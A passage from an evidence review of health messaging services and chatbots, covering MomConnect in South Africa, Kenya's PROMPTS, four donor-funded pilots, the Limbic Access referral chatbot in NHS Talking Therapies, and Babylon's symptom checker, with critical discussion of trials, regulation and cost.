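MomConnect's software sends scheduled messages whether or not anyone replies, so these messages don't make the service a chatbot. In the early years, the help desk wasn't a chatbot either, because people answered the questions. Few women used the help desk, so most only received the scheduled texts. Reach Digital Health's *Mobile health messaging service and helpdesk for South African mothers (MomConnect)* reports that 6% had sent a query, and *The MomConnect helpdesk* reports about 8%.

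The later automatic answers and WhatsApp menus make part of the service a scripted chatbot, and the South African National Department of Health now describes an "automated chatbot" alongside the staffed help desk. But MomConnect had already reached most of its intended users by the time these were added, so it is good evidence that a health service can adopt a messaging channel nationwide, and weaker evidence about chatbots. Its dialogue and channel were both simple. Its task was broader than sending appointment reminders, and people answered the questions that no stock answer covered.

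### Reach, cost and funding

By December 2017, 1.7 million women had registered for MomConnect at about 3,300 public health facilities, more than 95% of all such facilities. Over 60% of women attending public antenatal clinics that year signed up. Pillay and Motsoaledi knew of only five mobile health messaging programmes worldwide that had passed a million users, and of no other that covered more than 60% of its population.

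Reach Digital Health, the South African non-profit that operates MomConnect's technology, reports a total of 5.2 million mothers and about 280,000 active users a month in *MomConnect*, its 2026 entry in a project list kept by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The monthly figure is more informative because a running total can never fall. Reach Digital Health earlier reported 422,000 monthly users, when the total was 4.7 million.

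New registrations also seem to have slowed. The totals work out to about 500,000 a year up to 2017, but only around 200,000 a year between an April 2024 report and the 2026 entry. These figures come from different documents and may count users differently, but they suggest that MomConnect is now smaller than its headline total implies.

In a study that Pillay and Motsoaledi summarise, MomConnect sent about 80% of the intended messages. Many women also began registering without finishing, and the researchers estimated that fixing this would raise coverage by 12% to 19%. *Multiple pathways to scaling up and sustainability*, a study of digital health in South Africa, points to a likely cause: clinics are crowded and short of staff, so registering women leaves nurses less time for counselling and screening.

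Reach puts MomConnect's cost at about $0.38 per user per year. It calls this a maintenance cost, so the figure may leave out help desk salaries and nurses' time. After twelve years, MomConnect is a normal part of antenatal care, but private donors still fill gaps in its budget and pay for technical upgrades. Reach is handing the technology over to the health department, and the national treasury is due to take on the funding.

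### The move to WhatsApp

Reach reports that women engage with MomConnect ten times as much on WhatsApp as by SMS. WhatsApp messages can be longer and include menus, but the service now depends on another company's rules. For years, WhatsApp's terms allowed MomConnect to start a conversation only once a week, with a reminder of an upcoming appointment. A woman who did not reply received no health information. WhatsApp has since lifted this restriction for some programmes, including MomConnect.

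WhatsApp, the newer channel, is also less accessible than SMS in some ways. The health department's website describes the WhatsApp messages as English only, while SMS users can choose any of 11 official languages. WhatsApp also requires a suitable phone and an internet connection.

*MomConnect* (Kastrau, Symington and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of four versions of the service. The research organisation IDinsight ran the trial, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, paid for it. One group received the standard appointment reminders on WhatsApp. A second received health information matched to their stage of pregnancy, also on WhatsApp. A third received a shortened form of that information by SMS, and a fourth received the WhatsApp information plus a menu of further topics.

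No version detectably changed the share of women who attended at least eight antenatal visits, and the trial was large enough to rule out differences of more than five percentage points. With the standard reminders, 91% of babies had all six recommended vaccinations by the age of six weeks, and the share was three percentage points lower with the browsable menu. That gap could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons, but it led Kastrau and colleagues to advise against making the menu standard. The menu was the most chatbot-like of the four versions. Women who had it sent about six more messages than those with the standard reminders, with no sign that this improved their care.

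Women in the SMS group sent 67 fewer messages on average than those who received the same kind of information on WhatsApp. They also scored 0.13 standard deviations lower on a health knowledge test. The SMS texts were shorter, so the difference may reflect their content rather than the channel. Everyone in the trial had a phone that could run WhatsApp, so the results provide little evidence about women with basic phones.

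### What is known about health effects

Every woman in the IDinsight trial had some version of MomConnect, so the trial could not show whether the service is better than no service. But Reach cites "RCT-level evidence" that 96% of users attend antenatal care, compared with 76% nationally, and that 91% of their babies are immunised, compared with 86%. Neither comparison is between randomly assigned groups. The 76% matches the figure in a 2016 national survey, which counted women with at least four visits. Most MomConnect users sign up at an antenatal clinic, so they are already attending antenatal care when they join.

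In records from the Western Cape province, registered women had fewer stillbirths and other bad outcomes than unregistered women, but women at lower risk were also more likely to register, so such comparisons can be misleading. Kastrau and colleagues mention more direct evidence from one South African city, where mothers enrolled in a maternal messaging programme were more likely to attend appointments and complete their children's vaccinations. They call this study of 177 mothers a randomised trial, but its title describes a cohort study, which is more open to the same bias (Coleman, Black and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating the effect of maternal mHealth text messages*).

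India's Kilkari, a government service that delivers recorded messages about pregnancy and infancy by ordinary phone call, is a further reason for caution. In a randomised trial summarised by The Communication Initiative, most health outcomes did not differ significantly between women who did and did not receive the calls, even though about two thirds of subscribers listened to more than half of the content that reached them.

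A clean trial of MomConnect is probably no longer possible in South Africa, because nearly every public clinic already offers it. Kastrau and colleagues suggest testing it in a country that is just introducing it. Mozambique already has a version, and Reach planned another for Nigeria in 2026, so a government could still compare clinics that start early with clinics that start later.

### PROMPTS: software that sorts the questions

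Kenya's closest equivalent, PROMPTS, has had the kind of trial that MomConnect lacks. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, runs it. PROMPTS began as a checklist that community health workers went through with women after birth, according to *The role of the community of purpose in maternal mHealth interventions*. There were too few workers for the home visits, so Jacaranda turned the checklist into text messages. A woman now enrols at a public clinic or through a community health worker by giving her phone number, due date and preferred language. The service is free and works on basic phones.

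Women sent back more questions than the staff could handle. According to IDRC, a Canadian development agency that helped fund the service, the number soon passed 1,000 a day, and in 2019 Jacaranda added software to sort them. The software labels each message by subject and priority, then either sends automated guidance or passes the message to trained clinical staff, who are on duty day and night (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*).

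If a pregnant woman asks PROMPTS whether she can drink coffee, the software classifies this as a routine question about diet and sends a stock answer. If she writes that she is bleeding heavily, it should mark the message as urgent and pass it to a member of staff, who responds to high-priority cases within a minute. The software answered about 86% of messages itself. AI4D, a programme that supports AI projects in developing countries, reports that PROMPTS now receives over 5,000 messages a day. If the share is unchanged, staff answer about 700 of them.

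Unlike Woebot and Therabot, the software uses AI mainly to sort messages by who should answer them. Its most dangerous mistake would be to give an urgent message a low priority, because a stock reply about common pregnancy symptoms could then reassure a woman who needed to go to hospital.

In 2024 Jacaranda completed UlizaLlama, a Swahili language model built on Meta's Llama 3. Context's *Lack of African language AI tools deepens digital divide* reports that all the automated answers before then were written in advance. With UlizaLlama, as with other generative chatbots, clinicians can no longer approve every answer beforehand. The Global Health Network describes the model as a way to give more accurate and nuanced support in Swahili. It also describes separate algorithms that build a risk profile of each woman, so that the help desk can contact those at high risk before they ask for help.

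### The Kenyan trials

*A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior* (Jones, Kimenju and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of a forerunner of PROMPTS in Kiambu County, near Nairobi. The researchers recruited women who had just given birth and randomly assigned them to text messages or standard care alone. Those who received the messages sought more postpartum care and used more family planning. The trial was small, with fewer than 1,000 women at three facilities, and most of the researchers worked for Jacaranda.

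Vatsa and colleagues ran a much larger trial in 2021 and 2022, with 6,139 women at 40 health facilities. They randomly chose half of the facilities and invited women there to enrol in PROMPTS. They surveyed women in both groups by phone late in pregnancy and about two months after the birth.

The women at PROMPTS facilities did slightly better in five of the six areas measured. The gains were 0.09 standard deviations for newborn care, 0.08 for both knowledge and birth preparation, 0.07 for routine care and 0.06 for the content of postpartum care. A gain of 0.08 would move an average woman from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. The effect on the sixth area, seeking care for danger signs such as heavy bleeding, was not statistically significant. This is a little disappointing because the sorting software is mainly meant to catch urgent cases.

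These estimates may be slightly low, because about 15% of the women asked at PROMPTS facilities had not taken up the service and women at the other facilities could join on their own. But the women reported their own behaviour and knew whether they had the service, which could have inflated the estimates. The trial was too small to detect effects on deaths or illness. The evidence therefore supports a small improvement in knowledge and care, which may be worthwhile for a cheap service used by millions. The trial ended before UlizaLlama existed, so its results apply to the version with stock answers.

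### Four pilots in Peru, Kenya and Nigeria

MomConnect and PROMPTS are unusual. *Lessons from the Frontier* (Djimeu Wouabe, Handigol and Vickers, 2025) describes four health chatbots that had more difficulty. The Frontier Technologies Hub, which works with the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office to test new technology, has supported all four.

| Chatbot | Intended users | Replies | Channel |
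|---|---|---|---|
| Nena | Young adults in Kenya with questions about sexual health | Decision tree | WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger, website |
| Avatr | Breast cancer patients in Peru recovering from surgery | Generated from approved material | Mobile app |
| HelpMum | Parents in Nigeria with children due for vaccination | Generated from checked data | WhatsApp |
| Kem | Nigerians with long-term conditions such as hypertension | Scripted, later generated | mDoc's health platform |

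The four services offered general information, reminders and coaching, and referred people to clinics for anything more. None of them diagnosed illness or gave advice specific to a patient.

Even so, many people found them hard to use. Two patients in the Peruvian trial relied on a carer to operate the app. Some of Kem's users struggled to type, so its developer, mDoc, began testing speech input. Users also had trouble with long answers and medical terms, so mDoc shortened the replies and used plainer language. The George Institute (2025) switched a chatbot for community health workers in India from text to voice after one worker said she never typed on her phone and used voice messages instead.

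Language was also a barrier. The HelpMum team tested its prototype with about 25 people in Lagos and found that many of the intended users could not read English well enough. In Peru, the Avatr team looked for a language model that could converse in Quechua or Aymara, which are widely spoken in rural areas. It stayed with Spanish because the available models had been trained on too little text in those languages to be used safely. With a scripted service, translators can put a fixed set of messages into 11 languages, and a speaker of each can check them.

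### Nena's decision tree

Before building Nena, the Kenyan team held focus groups with 84 university students, which shaped what it covered. The students wanted private, non-judgemental information about sex, including about pleasure, which most health material leaves out. Vota (2025), in *4 Lessons Learned From Global Digital Health AI Chatbot Failures*, says these discussions led the team towards a decision tree. Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues say the team also doubted that a language model could produce accurate answers from the data available. This doubt seems to have decided how Nena replied.

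Users navigated Nena mainly by sending the number of a menu option. Many assumed it was more advanced and became confused when it couldn't answer their questions. When Nena offered only health information, 644 of 2,421 users (27%) came back. After the team added material on sexual pleasure, 1,204 of 2,445 (49%) did. Other things may have changed between the two periods, but the increase suggests that a scripted chatbot can hold people's interest if it covers what they want to know.

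Nena also made 1,119 referrals to a local clinic, but the team has no record of anyone using one. Some people may have made visits that the clinic did not note. Because the team had no connection to the clinic's records, it could not tell which referrals had succeeded.

The experience with Kem favours more advanced technology, contrary to the low-tech proposal. Users found its scripted answers limiting and the more complex AI more appealing and easier to use. A simple script can demand more of a user than a language model does, because a person who can speak a question in her own words doesn't have to work out which menu contains the answer. mDoc ended up with more advanced dialogue for some users and added a simpler USSD menu for people with basic phones.

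### The circle of evidence and partnership

The Avatr team wanted to help Peruvians who depend on public hospitals, especially outside the cities, but it could form a partnership only with Detecta, a clinic in Lima. Detecta's patients and doctors tested the chatbot, and its staff knew how to obtain ethical approval. The public institutions that serve the poorest patients did not join. Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues explain that such institutions expect rigour and certainty before they commit, which an early pilot cannot offer.

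A public health service wants evidence that a chatbot works for its patients before it agrees to a partnership, but the developer needs the service's patients, staff and records to produce that evidence. Vota calls this a "catch-22". Results from a private clinic only partly help, because its patients may be richer, better educated and more used to smartphones. The service's caution is reasonable, given that few chatbots have shown a lasting benefit.

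PROMPTS suggests that a service can move beyond a pilot by expanding in steps, each needing a little more trust than the last and producing evidence that could justify the next. Jacaranda first tested its messages at three facilities in one county, which required only a small commitment from the health service. It then expanded through agreements with regional and national officials, and by the time of the large trial more than 900 facilities were enrolling women. The Ministry of Health owned 37 of the 40 facilities in that trial.

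MomConnect was the health department's own service, so it did not need to win the department over as a partner. The department could introduce it nationwide without first proving that it improved health. But once almost every clinic offered MomConnect, no obvious comparison group remained, and the department still lacks a good estimate of the service's effects.

### Simple technology or government ownership?

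SMS clearly made a difference because a smartphone app would still have excluded many women in 2014, even though South Africa is better connected than most of sub-Saharan Africa. Frontier Tech Hub's *From scripts to systems* puts mobile internet use in the region at only 27% in 2023. Luxton's *Ethical implications of conversational agents in global public health* (2020) warns about cost and education barriers. These are lower for a free text message in a woman's own language, though she or someone near her still has to be able to read it.

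But SMS was available to everyone, and few programmes that used it grew so large. DIAL, which promotes digital technology for development, describes a Johnson & Johnson commitment to mobile services for mothers in six countries. Eight years later, the programmes in South Africa, India and Bangladesh had each reached more than a million mothers, and the other three had not. Population size explains part of this, but South Africa has far fewer people than India or Bangladesh, and its programme still achieved the highest coverage of any of its kind.

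The figures for each step from pregnancy to message help separate the effects of the health service and the technology. The antenatal service reached about 94% of pregnant South African women in 2015. Over 60% of those at public clinics registered with MomConnect in 2017, largely through the work of clinic staff following national instructions, although easy registration on a basic phone must have helped. The technology mattered most at the last step, where the system sent about 80% of the messages due to registered women. *Multiple pathways to scaling up and sustainability* likewise names national government leadership as the most notable reason for MomConnect's growth, along with widespread phone ownership and literacy.

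PROMPTS shows that a government doesn't need to own the service. The Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* estimates that PROMPTS reaches about 40% of pregnant women in Kenya, although Jacaranda still largely runs it. Like MomConnect, it uses text messages and enrols women through public clinics. Access to those clinics probably explains more of the two services' scale than how simple the software is or who owns it. A government can grant that access to an outside organisation, but it can give its own service access more quickly and more widely.

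Who owns a service may matter more for its survival than for its growth. Babylon's digital health service in Rwanda also worked with the government, but it closed after its British parent company collapsed in 2023. If donors or Reach withdrew from MomConnect, the South African health department would still have the clinics, the help desk and the authority to continue, but it would need to find money and technical staff.

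## Limbic Access: a chatbot inside the NHS referral process

MomConnect reaches women through clinics they already attend. Limbic Access also works inside an existing health service but does a much smaller job, replacing the form or phone call people use to ask for therapy. Its maker, the British company Limbic, also tested a language model for delivering therapy.

The service is NHS Talking Therapies, which treats anxiety and depression in England. Adults can refer themselves without a diagnosis or ask their GP to refer them, and some areas also accept people aged 16 or 17 (NHS, 2025). In the year to March 2024, the 155 local services received about 1.8 million referrals.

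The chatbot only collects information for a first appointment and offers no treatment. It runs in a chat window on the local service's website, so people need an internet connection but no app. Most of its dialogue consists of standard questions. The current version also uses machine learning to choose some questions and suggest what the person's main problem may be.

### From the website to the clinician's record

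*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The chatbot first checks the user's age and the location of their GP, and directs ineligible users elsewhere. It then collects contact and demographic details. At this point the user can submit a referral, but the chatbot offers further questions about their mental health, and about 97% continue.

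These questions include the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a scale of how much the person's problems interfere with work and social life. Users can also describe their problems in their own words. Talking Therapies services usually leave such questions to the first clinical assessment. Some services let people who complete them in the chatbot book that assessment straight away.

The software adds the answers to the patient's electronic record, which saves staff from copying them by hand. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, reviewed the chatbot in *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025). According to the review, the clinician receives a report with the patient's concerns, questionnaire scores, level of risk and likely diagnoses.

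A machine learning model estimates the likely diagnoses from the person's referral answers, and the chatbot can then add a questionnaire for a particular anxiety disorder. If social anxiety were the most likely diagnosis, for example, the chatbot could ask about fear of social situations, which the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 don't cover. The prediction is only advice, because the Talking Therapies manual requires a clinician to assess the person before anyone assigns a diagnosis.

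Limbic puts the model's accuracy at about 93%. According to NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025), the outside reviewers found it unclear whether the company's definition of accuracy was relevant. They also noted that nearly all the evidence concerned an older version without this model. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digital front door technologies* (2025) calls the older version "non AI-enabled", although Limbic's own papers describe it as an AI tool. The main published results are therefore better evidence about asking standard questions in a chat window than about machine learning.

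### When someone reports suicidal thoughts

People must answer the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts before they can book their own assessment, so that the service can take the risk into account when it sets the type of appointment. In Talking Therapies, if a referral raises concerns about someone's safety, a health professional usually contacts them and directs them to suitable help.

Escalation therefore depends on staff seeing the report and acting on it. NICE's guidance does not specify how soon they must act, or what the chatbot should display in the meantime. People can use the chatbot at night, when a service may have nobody available to call them. One expert NICE consulted was concerned about how the AI handles "risky utterances". In feedback from 17,931 users, 0.8%, or about 140 people, rated the process unhelpful and wrote that they needed immediate human attention.

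NICE's committee nevertheless judged the chatbot low risk. It reasoned that a clinician still makes the decisions and that people can refer themselves in other ways.

### More referrals, especially from minority groups

The main evidence on access comes from a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine* by Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues. All six authors were affiliated with Limbic, one also with University College London. They compared 14 services that introduced the chatbot with 14 similar services that used an ordinary web form. The study covered about 129,400 referrals in the three months before and after each launch.

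According to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 at the services with the chatbot and from 30,425 to 32,240 at the others. The published increases are 15% and 6%, but these counts give 17.5% for the first. Habicht and colleagues seem to have divided the increase by the later total, which understates the result. If referrals to the services with the chatbot had grown only as fast as at the others, they would have received about 3,550 fewer, or roughly 250 per service.

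The increases were larger in several minority groups.

| Referrals from | Services with the chatbot | Comparison services |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +17.5% | +6% |
| Asian and Asian British people | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British people | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary people | +179% | −5% |

The last row probably represents few people, because only about 2% of users who left written feedback belonged to a gender minority.

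The researchers' summary, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, credits two features: users did not have to talk to a human, and the questions made them more aware that they needed treatment. The feedback supports the first explanation only for gender minorities, 12.4% of whom mentioned the absence of a human, compared with 8.9% of men and women. Asian and Black users did not mention it significantly more often than white users, but they more often wrote that the process had helped them recognise their problems (15% compared with 10%).

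The study did not assign services to the chatbot at random. A service that buys a chatbot may also redesign its website or advertise more, and either could bring in more people. More referrals also may not mean more treatment. NICE's clinical experts said the important figure is now the number of people who have an assessment and then a course of treatment, currently about 670,000 a year. With the same number of therapists, extra referrals could simply lengthen the queue, although the study reported no harm to waiting times.

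### Assessment time, dropout and recovery

The 2023 study by Rollwage and colleagues covered 64,862 patients at nine services run by one provider, Everyturn Mental Health. About a third had used the chatbot, and the rest had come by phone, web form, GP referral or another route. The study had eight authors, including all six from the *Nature Medicine* study, and Everyturn was among their affiliations.

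| Measure | Chatbot | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of clinical assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Changed to another level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered by the end of treatment | 58.0% | 27.4% |

The shorter assessments are plausible because the chatbot had already collected the personal details and questionnaire answers that clinicians spent about 8.5 minutes collecting from other patients. Limbic attributes the other four minutes saved to the model's suggestions, but the study used the version without that model. More likely, Everyturn used the chatbot's scores to book shorter appointments for milder cases. Clinicians also took about two minutes to read the chatbot's information, possibly outside the appointment, so the net time saved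 may be smaller.

The recovery figures are much harder to believe, because a better referral form is unlikely to double the share of patients who recover. Among chatbot users who did not complete the clinical questions, 46.9% recovered, compared with 27.4% of patients who came through other routes. Most of the gap therefore existed even when clinicians had not received the full information that was supposed to help them, which suggests another explanation.

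People who choose a chatbot probably differ from those who use other routes, perhaps in motivation, and Rollwage and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule this out. They used the level of treatment each patient received to adjust for severity, but had no demographic data on people who used other routes. The same doubt applies to dropout, which did not differ significantly between chatbot users who completed the clinical questions and those who did not.

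Rollwage and colleagues argue against this explanation by citing another study, in which providers that adopted the chatbot had better overall recovery rates than similar providers without it. If the chatbot had merely attracted patients who were likely to recover anyway, a provider's overall rate should not have changed. This is a reasonable argument, but the providers also chose whether to adopt the chatbot, and those that did may have made other improvements at the same time.

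Limbic has also run a randomised trial. Veeva's *Evaluate treatment outcomes for AI enabled information collection tool* describes a plan to assign 5,400 people to the standard chatbot or a version with machine learning, excluding anyone in crisis. The trial could show whether machine learning improves care, but not whether the chatbot works better than a web form, because both groups used a chatbot. The trial ended in December 2024, and in July 2025 NICE found no public results.

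Veeva's *Evaluation of a conversational information collection tool to access talk therapy* describes another company study, which compares the chatbot with other routes among 104,874 people. Limbic had completed it by January 2026. This study is also observational, so its size will not remove the doubt about whether people who choose the chatbot differ from those who use other routes.

Limbic can study so many people because services already record waiting times, dropout and recovery for every patient. Recruiting people to a separate trial is much harder. In *Real world testing of an artificial intelligence conversational agent*, researchers tested a support chatbot from another company, Wysa, among people waiting for Talking Therapies in London. They screened 2,161 patients and randomised 76.

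### What an English service checks before adoption

A chatbot for an English public service faces several checks, and different organisations are responsible for them.

| Step | What it checks | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device rules | Whether the product is a device, how risky it is, and whether it is safe for its intended purpose | The maker, with an outside audit for higher-risk classes |
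| Safety standard DCB0129 | Whether the maker has found and reduced clinical hazards in its software | The maker |
| Safety standard DCB0160 | Whether the service can use the software safely in its own setting | The service |
| Data protection law | Whether the use of patients' data is lawful, necessary and secure | The maker and the service |
| Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) | Clinical safety, data protection, security, connection to other systems, and ease of use | The maker supplies evidence and the buyer reviews it |
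| NICE review | Whether the benefits justify the cost | A NICE committee |
| Local purchasing | Price, contract and fit with the service | The service or the body that funds it |

As in the United States, a chatbot's status as a medical device depends mainly on its intended purpose. Software that organises patient data to help with a diagnosis can fall into Class I, the lowest-risk class. If clinicians could use it for direct diagnosis, it is likely to fall into Class IIa. The older version of Limbic Access was in Class I, as is Wysa's competing referral chatbot. The version of Limbic Access with the prediction model is in Class IIa. A simpler product can therefore face lighter regulation, but it also gets less outside scrutiny. Of the three products NICE considered, only Limbic Access had undergone an external audit.

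Of the two safety standards, DCB0129 requires Limbic to consider what would happen if its software failed to record an answer about suicide, while DCB0160 requires the service to consider who will read such an answer on a Saturday night. The service must also reassess the risks when the software changes, a step that might have caught the upgrade to Tessa.

Data protection is especially important here because the chatbot collects intimate information before the person has met anyone from the service. The company and the service have to agree what data they need, who can see it and how long to keep it. The DTAC brings much of this evidence together in one assessment, so buyers do not have to devise their own questions.

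Many services were already using Limbic Access routinely when NICE reviewed it. Limbic first tested the chatbot on 7,176 patients with one provider, then sold it to others. By the time of the review, the company reported more than 350,000 referrals. In July 2025, NICE recommended Limbic Access and Wysa's chatbot for three years, on condition that both meet the DTAC and that the companies collect more evidence. Services can pay for them from ordinary NHS budgets during that period, after which NICE will decide whether to recommend routine adoption.

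### Where a pilot is likely to stall

No one knows which step stops the most pilots, but NICE's papers point to the work of moving from one site to many. During a pilot, a research team can copy answers into patients' records by hand and watch for problems. A service that buys the product needs a reliable connection to its own records system, trained staff and a safety assessment, and the next service has to repeat much of this work.

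NICE warned in its original plan for the review that connecting a chatbot to records can be "complex and costly". The later assessment found no sign of serious difficulty with Limbic Access or Wysa's chatbot, but both products had already succeeded. Clinical experts said safety assurance can also be expensive, and NICE had no figures for its cost.

NICE considered a third chatbot, AskFirst, but made no recommendation because it found no relevant studies and the company supplied no information.

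Limbic's pricing makes buying the chatbot less risky for a service. There is no set-up fee, and each referral costs between £4.20 and £6.59, depending on volume. An average service might receive 4,800 to 7,400 referrals a year through the chatbot, which would cost roughly £32,000 to £45,000. Limbic can also reach many sites through one customer by selling to a provider like Everyturn, which runs several services.

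An assessment costs the NHS about £186, so saving about two minutes of a clinician's time would cover the chatbot's fee. If it saved no time, each referral would need to add the equivalent of about three hours of life in full health to meet NICE's usual standard of value. Neither calculation includes the costs of training and safety assurance.

### NHS England's objections

The strongest published criticism came from NHS England, the body that oversees the service. Its representatives argue in NICE's *Draft Guidance Themed Comments* that the time saved is too short to help services see more patients. Services usually allow one and a half to two hours for each assessment, including paperwork. A clinician who saves 12 minutes per assessment would have to complete at least eight, or 14 hours of work, to make room for one more. NHS England wanted clinicians to use the time for better conversations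 with patients.

Its greater concern was misdiagnosis. Talking Therapies services often mistake conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder, social anxiety and post-traumatic stress for depression or general anxiety, and these conditions need different treatments. A correct prediction could alert the clinician to a condition they would have missed, but an incorrect one could lead them towards the wrong diagnosis. Limbic reports that its suggestions do not seem to bias clinicians. Its evidence includes a test with 20 correct and 20 incorrect suggestions, which is too small to rule out a modest bias.

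NHS England also pointed out that a chatbot could raise the overall recovery rate even if some patients did worse. It could free time for clinicians to build patients' confidence in therapy, which would help most patients, while increasing misdiagnosis of the less common conditions.

NHS England called the omission of diagnoses from the draft plan for collecting evidence "unacceptable". NICE changed the plan, which now recommends comparing clinicians' diagnoses with and without the model's suggestions, and checking both against a standard diagnostic interview. But NICE did not assess the prediction feature, because diagnosis was outside the scope of its review. Its recommendation covers the chatbot as a way to collect information.

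Limbic objected that NICE had undervalued its evidence, which included peer-reviewed studies with more than 120,000 patients. NICE acknowledged the studies but kept its conditions. It noted that most of the information came from the companies or from authors affiliated with them, and called for independent research.

Patients also had reservations. In NICE's survey of 433 people, 82% were willing to use digital technology before an assessment, but some worried about privacy or preferred to talk to a person. The digital form they had used was usually not Limbic Access, and only 9% recalled being offered an alternative to it. This matters because NICE's view that the chatbots are unlikely to disadvantage anyone depends on services keeping other routes open. One expert noted that the technology was not available in other languages.

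### Current use

In July 2025, NICE reported that about 40% of Talking Therapies services used Limbic Access, which would be around 62 of the 155. By April 2026, Limbic was claiming 45%, or about 70 services, and more than 500,000 patients. Limbic says it "has served" these services, so its figure may include former customers.

No independent trial comparing Limbic Access with an ordinary web form appears to have been published by December 2026. Regulators are still working out how to assess such products. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) describes a scheme, launched in November 2026, in which the UK's medical device regulator and NICE will work with developers to find suitable ways to test AI for mental health.

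## Symptom triage for the public: Babylon and the NHS App

Limbic Access is for people who have already decided to seek therapy. A triage chatbot has the harder task of judging from someone's symptoms which service they need and how soon. Babylon Health, a London company that Ali Parsa founded in 2013, built the best-known British example.

Babylon's symptom checker ran in a smartphone app. Its dialogue was fairly simple, since users mostly chose from prepared answers, but its task was extremely broad, because they could ask about any complaint from a rash to chest pain.

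### From symptoms to advice

*Does an App a Day Keep the Doctor Away?* describes how users searched a standard list of symptoms, picked the closest match and answered follow-up questions. The app then listed possible conditions and suggested what to do next, such as resting at home or seeing a doctor. Babylon also employed doctors, so the app could connect users to one directly.

The checker did not use a large language model. It relied on a probabilistic model, a network of risk factors, diseases and symptoms with numbers for how strongly each was linked to the others. The program started with how common each condition was among people like the user, then revised the probabilities after every answer using Bayes's theorem:

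P(condition given answer) = P(answer given condition) × P(condition) ÷ P(answer)

Suppose a man reports chest pain, and the model has only two explanations for it, a strained muscle (90% likely) and a heart attack (10%). The app asks whether the pain spreads to his arm, and he says yes. If 40% of people with a heart attack would say yes, but only 5% of those with a strained muscle would, the probability of a heart attack rises to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.045), or about 47%. These numbers are invented, and the real model covered far more conditions.

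Choosing the advice was a separate step. In this example a strained muscle is still slightly more likely, but the app should send the man to hospital because missing a heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary trip. Designers have to decide how cautious to make the app. A very cautious app sends many people to hospital who could have stayed at home (over-triage), while a less cautious one tells some people with emergencies to wait (under-triage).

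The calculation depends on what the user enters. If the man doesn't notice the pain in his arm, or picks "indigestion" from the list, the advice can be wrong even if the calculation is correct.

### The 2018 accuracy claims

In June 2018, Babylon announced that its software had scored 81% on questions from the exam that British doctors take to become GPs, compared with an average pass mark of 72%. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, objected that the company had used publicly available revision material, which might not represent the real exam.

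Babylon also published a comparison of its symptom checker with seven doctors, using 100 written cases. The checker identified the condition about as well as the doctors, and its triage advice was safe in 97% of cases, compared with an average of 93% for the doctors.

Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong examined this comparison in *The Lancet* later that year. One doctor's poor results had pulled down the human average, and the company had not tested whether the differences could be due to chance. The clinicians who judged the diagnoses often disagreed with one another. Fraser, Coiera and Wong concluded that the study offered no convincing evidence that the checker could outperform doctors in realistic conditions, and that it might do much worse.

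Their most important objection was that doctors had played the patients and entered the symptoms. A doctor pretending to have a heart attack knows that arm pain matters, but a member of the public may not. The test therefore measured the software's reasoning when it received good information, which is only part of what a patient needs from it.

Other symptom checkers had mixed results too. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, a 2022 review, found that symptom checkers put the right condition first in only 19% to 38% of cases, though their advice on where to seek care was more often right. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) put accuracy at roughly 48% to 90%. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* found no overall improvement between 2015 and 2020, when the median was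 about 56%.

Such percentages can be misleading because missing an emergency and sending someone to hospital unnecessarily have different consequences. A checker that sent everybody to hospital would never miss an emergency, but it would be useless for triage. According to Shaw and colleagues, NHS 111, England's urgent care phone and online service, uses fixed algorithms designed to err towards recommending more urgent care when information is limited.

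### What regulators said

The UK government guidance *Appendix 1 symptom checkers* places a symptom checker in Class I, like the older version of Limbic Access, unless it allows "direct diagnosis". A product does so if it provides a diagnosis itself or if its maker claims that it can do a clinician's diagnostic work. For products aimed at the public, even a provisional diagnosis may count.

Babylon registered its symptom checker as a Class I medical device, so it did not need an outside audit. Under current guidance, either the checker's list of possible conditions or the company's comparisons with doctors might have put it in a higher class.

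David Watkins, an NHS consultant, spent several years posting examples of what he considered dangerous advice from the checker, including missed warning signs of heart attacks. In December 2020, the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator, wrote to him that it shared his concerns, but the checker stayed on the market.

Canadian critics described the opposite error, with Babylon's checker recommending emergency care for conditions that people could have managed in the community (*Virtual care*, 2020). No one independent of the company had rigorously examined the algorithms, and perhaps no one ever would, because they were proprietary. Alberta's privacy commissioner also opened an investigation into how the app handled personal information.

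### GP at Hand and payment per patient

Babylon entered routine NHS care before these disputes were settled. In 2017, it backed a trial of an NHS 111 triage app, which people downloaded more than 15,500 times and used for more than 9,700 triages. That November, it began offering NHS care through GP at Hand, a London practice whose patients had video appointments through the app and could visit a clinic if necessary.

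*A systemic longitudinal case study of the eMed GP at hand* describes how the practice quickly became one of the largest and fastest-growing in England. Patients and staff said they were satisfied with it, and Matt Hancock, then health secretary, endorsed it enthusiastically. Critics said there was little evidence that it improved patients' health or made the NHS more efficient.

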